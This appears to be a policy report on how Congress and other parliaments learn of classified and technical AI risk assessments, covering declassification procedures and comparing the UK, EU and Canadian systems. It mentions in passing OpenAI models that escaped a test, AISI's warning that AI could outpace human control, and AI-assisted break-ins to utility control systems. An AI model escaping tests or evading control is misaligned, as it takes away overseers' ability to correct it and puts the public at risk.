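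A first look would add fairly little burden, since the companies had already reported their findings to the government. A clearance requirement would be a much greater burden. It could exclude foreign researchers, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers feared losing access to their own work. Fewer people would also be able to find mistakes, as Blaze did with the Clipper Chip. The pause had already delayed Anthropic's cryptography research by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are of general ability, so they don't show how close China is in code-breaking, but they suggest that American companies can't pause for long without losing their lead.

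The NSA did not clearly confirm the pause. Barrett reported on 8 December that the agency was pushing back on reports that it had asked for one. The same day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

### What Congress knew about the findings

No public account shows that anyone told Congress about the encryption findings before 2 December. VandeHei described conversations between the administration and the companies but did not mention legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", but did not mention Congress either. The NSA did brief Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that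 the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The intelligence committees may have heard about the findings in secret, and if so they had good reason not to announce the briefing. But the reporting laws cover intelligence activities, so they don't clearly require the agencies to pass on a company's discovery. If Congress wasn't told, that would matter because members were negotiating AI safety bills in September and might have written them differently had they known that models were close to breaking some encryption.

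A committee could ask the NSA when it first told any member of Congress and which committees it informed. The agency could answer in public, because the dates would reveal nothing about the mathematics.

### Lawful ways to release secret material

The easiest way to make part of a classified briefing public is for the agency to write an unclassified summary. Intelligence officers sometimes do this with a "tear line", a mark on a report below which the text is safe to share more widely. A member should ask for the summary when requesting the briefing, because officials have less reason to write one afterwards. But the agency chooses the words, as it did in the public version of the Iraq estimate, and members who know that the summary is misleading can't publicly explain exactly why.

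A member can also ask for declassification. Under the 2009 order, senior officials may release properly classified information if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular document, and can appeal to a panel of several agencies if it refuses, but the first answer alone can take a year, which makes the process nearly useless for an assessment of an AI model. A member of the relevant committee can also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, to recommend release.

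Even a bipartisan request to publish can fail. In 2026 Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the administration to publish by 15 May a secret court opinion on the surveillance of Americans, and it refused. Wyden (2026), a member of the committee, then described the court's findings in a classified letter and left it at Senate Security, the office that holds secret material for senators. In an unclassified letter of 3 June, Wyden urged colleagues and their cleared staff to read the classified one before they voted on the surveillance law. This was a lawful way to inform the whole Senate without the president's agreement, but it did not inform the public. It also carried a political risk. In April, The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) had reported that Cotton warned of "consequences" as the dispute over the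 opinion became personal.

Congress also has its own procedures for publishing secrets. In the House, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information if it decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. It must then notify the president and wait five days. If the president personally objects in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the danger outweighs the public interest, the committee can refer the question to the full House, which debates it in secret and then votes. The Senate has a similar rule, under which the intelligence committee consults both party leaders before it notifies the president. Other committees have no such procedure, so a commerce chair who wanted to publish an AI assessment would need the intelligence committee's help.

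Neither chamber appears to have used these rules to publish something over a president's objection. The House committee used its rule in January 2018, when the Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump supported the release and declassified the memo within days. When the committee voted to release a Democratic reply prepared under Adam Schiff, Trump objected, and the public received a redacted version about two weeks later. In practice, material that helps the president is much easier to publish than material that embarrasses the administration.

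The last protection is the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause. It bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members about what they say in either chamber, so prosecutors can't charge a senator for reading a secret aloud on the Senate floor. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court ruled the following year that the clause protected Gravel and any aide who had helped him at the meeting, but not their later arrangement with a private publisher. The clause also generally doesn't cover press releases or television interviews.

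A chamber can still punish its own members, even by expelling them. A senator who used this protection to name a broken encryption algorithm could do damage that no later vote would undo. Using the protection makes more sense for exposing wrongdoing that officials refuse to acknowledge, after the other routes have failed.

### Turner's warning about a Russian weapon

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, announced that the committee had given all members of Congress access to information about a "serious national security threat". He did not say what the threat was, but he asked President Biden to declassify all the information about it.

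The committee had followed the rules for sharing secrets with colleagues when it voted 23–1 to let every House member read the material in a secure room. Turner's separate public statement contained no secret details and did not use the House's disclosure procedure, which would have required a vote and a five-day wait.

Within hours, news organisations reported that the threat involved Russia, space and possibly a nuclear weapon. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he was surprised that Turner had gone public, because he had already arranged to brief House leaders the next day. Jim Himes, the committee's top Democrat, said the threat was significant but not a cause for panic. On 15 February the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, but said that Russia had not deployed it and that it posed no immediate danger to anyone. A spokesman said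 intelligence officials had serious concerns about broad declassification and had thought it better to approach Russia privately first.

Turner said the committee had consulted the administration about notifying members. Andy Ogles, who later chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked the Speaker to investigate Turner. Ogles suspected that the warning was meant to win votes for aid to Ukraine and for a surveillance law. There is no public proof of that motive, but Turner supported both measures, and the timing made the suspicion easy to believe.

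The administration confirmed the basic facts within a day of Turner's statement, and by April American diplomats were openly asking the United Nations Security Council to pass a resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in space. Russia vetoed it. Without Turner's statement, officials would probably still have spoken about the weapon, but perhaps much later. The statement also put intelligence sources at some risk, because it led journalists to look for the details, and officials soon supplied them anonymously.

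A better warning would have contained the three facts that the White House released on 15 February: the weapon was for use against satellites, Russia had not deployed it, and nobody was in immediate danger. If Turner had negotiated that wording first, the public would have learned more and worried less. The NSA made a similar mistake in December 2026, although it at least told people what to do. Before mentioning an alarming AI capability in public, a member should ask the agency to agree on a few sentences that can be released. If the agency refuses, the member can ask the intelligence committee to start the formal procedure, which gives the president five days to object.

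### Splitting an assessment into two parts

Officials often treat a whole assessment as secret because one sentence in it is. They could divide it as follows:

1. Break the assessment into single claims.
2. For each claim, write down who could use it to do harm, and how. If nobody can answer, publish it.
3. Check whether the claim is already public, or whether an outsider could easily work it out.
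4. Try to remove the harmful detail before withholding the claim, but keep the probability, the caveats and any dissent.
5. Read the public claims together, in case they reveal something that each one hides on its own.
6. Give everything that stays secret a date or event after which officials will release it or review it again.
7. Ask someone without a clearance what they conclude from the public part. Someone who has read both parts should then correct any false impression.

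Suppose a committee received the following assessment in December 2026. It is constructed, like the public version below:

> "An employee of a Chinese AI company reported in October that its unreleased model broke into 14 of 20 test copies of a control system used by American water utilities. NSA testers then broke into 9 of 20 copies with an American model, using a flaw in the login software. About 1,100 utilities run the system. The manufacturer expects to have a fix on 1 March. We estimate a 65% chance that the Chinese company will release its model by 1 June 2027. One agency estimates 40% because it doubts the employee."

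The Chinese company could use the first sentence to find the employee, so all of it has to stay secret. The result of the American test is useful to the public and reveals nothing about a spy. However, knowing the flaw would help an attacker until the utilities have installed the repair. Officials can warn those utilities directly in the meantime.

The forecast is harder to publish. Publishing it as written would reveal that Americans know about one company's unreleased model. Officials could refer to "a foreign company" instead, but they couldn't reuse the 65%, because another company might release a similar model first. The analysts would need a new estimate for the broader question. Suppose they arrive at 75%, and the dissenting agency at 50%.

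| Subject | Public part | Secret part |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | No details | The employee's report, for as long as the employee is at risk |
| American test | 9 successes in 20 attempts | The flaw, until 1 May 2027 |
| Utilities | Some water utilities are affected | The product and number of utilities, until 1 May 2027 |
| Forecast | 75%, with one agency at 50%, for any foreign company | The company and the original estimates, with a review on 1 June 2027 |

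An uncleared reader of this public part might conclude that American models are the best at this attack, because the only test result in it is American. A cleared reader would know that the Chinese model may have done better. Officials can't correct the impression fully without exposing the employee, but they can say that some of the evidence is missing. The public version might then read:

> "American testers used an AI model to break into a control system that some US water utilities run. They succeeded in 9 of 20 laboratory attempts. The manufacturer is preparing a fix, and we have told the affected utilities how to protect themselves until it is ready. We estimate a 75% chance that a foreign company will release a model with similar skill by 1 June 2027. One agency estimates 50%. Some of the evidence about foreign models is secret, and the American result may not be the best that any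 model has achieved. We will name the product and describe the flaw by 1 May 2027."

A member could read this warning aloud at a hearing, ask a water company what it had done in response, and use the warning to explain a vote. If the agency hadn't published the product's name by 1 May, the committee's staff would need to ask for it.

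## How parliaments outside the United States are informed

On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning about encryption, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of an official assessment of AI risk aloud to a parliamentary committee. He published the letter the same afternoon. Most British MPs have less access to secret intelligence than a US senator, yet they heard this assessment within a day of his receiving it. What a parliament learns about AI depends on who may see secrets, who assesses the technology, and what is made public.

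| | Who may see secrets | Who judges AI models | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any member in principle, but mostly the intelligence committees | The NSA, CAISI and the companies | Some CAISI tests and agency summaries |
| United Kingdom | Nine members of one committee | The AI Security Institute | Test results, ministers' statements, redacted reports |
| European Union | A few members, case by case | The AI Office and a scientific panel | The legal threshold, but few company safety reports |
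| Canada | Up to 11 members of one committee | A government institute and outside witnesses | Redacted reviews and open hearings |

### Britain's nine cleared members

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees the British spy agencies for both chambers. Parliament created it in 1994 and strengthened it in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each chamber then appoints its own members. Ministers can't serve on it. The Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* lists five Labour members, two Conservatives, a Liberal Democrat and a peer with no party.

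These nine members routinely read highly classified material. Other committees also deal with security, but they lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff to handle secrets regularly. By convention, ministers can also brief opposition leaders in confidence, a little like Gang of Eight briefings in the United States, except that no law provides for it.

The committee can require information about most of the agencies' work, but it needs ministers' agreement to examine a current operation. It can't publish a report until the prime minister has confirmed that nothing in it would harm the agencies, or the committee has removed anything that would. Asterisks mark each cut, so readers know that something is missing, unlike readers of the 2002 public paper on Iraq. The prime minister's role can also delay publication. A report on Russian interference came out only after the December 2019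 election, and the Institute for Government thinks the government held it back because of its conclusions rather than to protect secrets.

The committee has also been short of staff. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the government cut the committee's office from about 15 posts to nine while the agencies grew. At times the committee could not perform its legal duties. The government has since agreed to pay for more staff. Elections also cause gaps, and there was no committee between May and December 2024.

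The committee's remit also omits the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government. The agreement that lists the bodies it oversees covers MI5, MI6, GCHQ and several others. The committee argues that it should oversee all security work wherever it takes place, but successive governments had not updated the list when it wrote its annual report. As a result, the committee can read classified material but doesn't clearly oversee the institute, and the MPs who question the institute's staff can't routinely see that material. Congress has much the same mismatch between its intelligence and commerce committees.

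The ISC has said very little about AI in public. Its annual report includes two short passages in a summary of the agencies' own threat assessment: states and criminals already use AI to increase the number and impact of cyberattacks, and the most capable states will probably use it to build more advanced ones. The committee's website listed no AI inquiry in early 2026, and the closest is its inquiry into cloud computing, which began in May 2021. Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament that he had received the inquiry's report in January and that the government had replied in March. The report and the reply are both secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover AI.

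A member of Parliament asked in 2026 whether the government would let the Intelligence and Security Committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who mislead it. Jarvis (2026) replied for the government in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the current arrangements "remain fit for purpose".

The committee did gain one unusual role that year. When MPs demanded documents about Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, the government agreed to let the ISC decide what to release from the papers the government considered too sensitive to publish. MPs could try the same approach with a disputed AI assessment, so that a cross-party group would decide what the public may read instead of the department that wrote it.

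### What the AI Security Institute tells Parliament

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main source of technical judgement for British ministers and MPs. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023. It is not a regulator, and companies let it test their models voluntarily.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes a good deal. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's first general report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. In 2026 it published further work on hacking and on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Backbench MPs and American congressional aides can read all of this without a security clearance.

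Ministers are less consistent about which models the institute has seen. In January 2026 a member asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. The silence in January may have had a commercial reason, but ministers were willing to name models when it made the government look well prepared.

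Committees mostly get answers by asking in public. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, sent the AI minister four questions about the OpenAI models that had escaped a test. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she set a deadline two weeks away and said she would publish the reply. Three days later the minister made a written statement to the whole House, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), about that incident and others, including one that AISI itself had reported. He also told MPs that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. The five US senators' letter of August has had no known public reply.

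The institute has sometimes been hard to reach. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to keep both chambers updated on its work. But Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee's request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute eventually offered a date during a recess, when members were away.

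Byrne's committee held its entire session in public on 13 October, in a better format than most of those in Washington. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence, and AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal right to test a model, any duty on companies to report incidents, and any power to stop a release.

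The letter Burnham read out came from AISI and had reached him the day before. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

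MPs could read the institute's reasoning and ask other experts about it, which they couldn't have done after a classified briefing. But the central judgement is vague, because "could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% one, and the passages Burnham read contain no probability. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the numbers, MPs couldn't tell whether that meant a rise from five to ten or from 500 to 1,000, or whether people had become better at recognising such attacks.

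According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Neither the committee nor the principles give AISI a legal right to test a model. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Even a parliament with fully open proceedings can depend on what companies choose to disclose.

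*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If it criticises a company harshly in front of MPs, the company could refuse to share its next model. A legal right of access to models would remove most of that pressure, but many of the companies are American or Chinese, and a British law might be hard to enforce against them.

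### ControlAI's briefings

The advocacy group ControlAI also briefs British legislators. Since November 2024 it has approached them individually, mostly by cold email, to warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It says it has briefed more than 150 UK parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

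The group asks lawmakers to sign a public statement and treats each signature as evidence that the lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, about one in 15 of its members, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

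That is about three signatures for every four meetings, which is a high rate. But lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more worried than those who ignore the email. The assessment compares ControlAI's sign-ups with those of other British campaigns and does not measure changes in policy. ControlAI would learn more from a randomised trial like the one Adam Zelizer ran with US state legislators.

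The signatories' support is also easy to overstate. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. For a Labour MP, that meant supporting a policy from the party's 2024 manifesto. ControlAI itself wants to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future, as it described in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, but signing the statement doesn't show support for a prohibition.

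ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the Lords in January 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, one of its named supporters, spoke in the debate on 8 January and mentioned an AI-run spying campaign that Anthropic had detected (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In the other, on 29 January, the minister began by praising AI's "transformative potential" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). ControlAI also drafted a bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. In July, Ahmed reported that support was growing among politicians in London and that the peer Luciana Berger was leading the campaign in the Lords (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

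Britain still had no law on frontier AI in November. When Burnham explained his change of position, he credited AISI, other leaders and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI may have made MPs more receptive to his warning, but there is no public evidence that it changed government policy.

ControlAI chooses the evidence in its briefings and proposes a remedy, so a legislator who hears only from ControlAI gets one side of a disputed question. The same is true of a company's demonstration, and ControlAI is at least open about what it wants. MPs can also read a neutral source, the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), which introduces the subject and notes that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

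### The European Parliament

The European Parliament's 720 members have very little access to classified information. National security is the responsibility of the EU's member states, whose intelligence agencies answer to national parliaments, so there is no European intelligence agency for the Parliament to oversee.

Two agreements with the Council, which represents national governments, give the European Parliament some access to classified documents. A 2002 agreement lets the Council show sensitive defence documents to the Parliament's president and a special committee of five members. A 2014 agreement covers other subjects and lets particular members read classified documents if they need them for their work, normally in a secure room. A government that supplied the information can refuse to share it. If French intelligence had a good source inside a Chinese laboratory, most members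 would probably never hear of it.

The EU has more legal power over frontier models than Britain does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and test models itself. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can send a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The act does not require anyone to send these alerts to the European Parliament, and it is unclear whether the panel has ever issued one.

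Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle than classification for members of the European Parliament who want to know about a particular model. Developers submit their safety reports to the AI Office in confidence. Members can question Commission officials, who must protect commercial secrets when they answer.

Under EU law, a model is presumed to need the strictest rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is public, so any legislator can read it and argue that it is wrong, whereas the NSA's test for a covered frontier model is classified. A count of operations is a crude guide to danger, since a well-designed model can achieve more with fewer operations, and the Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold.

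### Canada's committee

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), created by a 2017 law, resembles the ISC. It has up to 11 members from several parties and both chambers, all with Top Secret clearances. The prime minister can order cuts to its reports before Parliament sees them. As passed, the 2017 law stops members from relying on parliamentary privilege if they reveal a secret, while a US senator who revealed one on the Senate floor would be safe from prosecution.

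The committee's reports can take months to reach Parliament. The prime minister received its 2024 annual report on 4 March 2025, but Parliament did not receive it until 15 September, according to NSICOP's *2024 Annual Report of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians* (2025). A general election explains part of the delay, but a report on frontier models would have become outdated in those six months.

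When NSICOP began a review of terrorist financing in November 2025, it had not announced one on AI. NSIRA, a separate watchdog whose members are not legislators, was reviewing AI instead. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress that December. The review covers how Canadian agencies use AI, not what frontier models or rival states can do. For example, the spy service was about to test AI for transcribing and translating recordings, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

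Canadian legislators heard about those dangers in open hearings. One witness told a committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to a transcript published by the Government of Canada. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings. Its staff testified at them, as did Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon, who had both spoken at private sessions for US senators. Legislators in different countries may therefore seem to reach the same view independently when they have heard from the same few people.

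Italy's equivalent committee, COPASIR, gave AI only limited attention in its annual report, according to Decode39. In all three countries, the legislators with the best access to classified information have published little about AI. They may be doing more in private, as the ISC's closed report on cloud computing suggests.

### Differences that matter in practice

Congress can brief a whole chamber on secret material, as it did in July 2023, but there is no public record of a classified AI briefing for all British MPs. In a vote on AI, an ordinary MP would have to trust the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), who can't explain their reasons. The ISC held 35 full meetings in two years. If it took up AI, its members and their vetted staff could spend an afternoon questioning an official about an assessment, which a session for a whole chamber doesn't allow.

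Ministers' presence in Parliament probably matters more than the secrecy rules. Burnham had to answer questions from committee chairs in person, which an American president never has to do, and he used the occasion to publish the AISI letter.

Congress has the power to publish secrets over a president's objection but appears never to have used it, so its formal rules differ less from those of other parliaments than they seem to.

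Having a public testing body makes a clearer difference, because AISI's results let legislators check part of what a minister or company says about a model. Those results are just as useful to legislators in Washington or Brussels. Britain and the United States also share some secret findings. The NSA briefed British cyber officials on the encryption weaknesses, but it is unclear whether anyone told the ISC.

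Nobody has measured whether legislators in any of these systems understand AI better than those in the others, or whether they write better laws as a result. The public doesn't know how often the cleared committees discuss AI. The ISC already publishes how many meetings it holds, and it could add how many dealt with AI without revealing anything an adversary could use.
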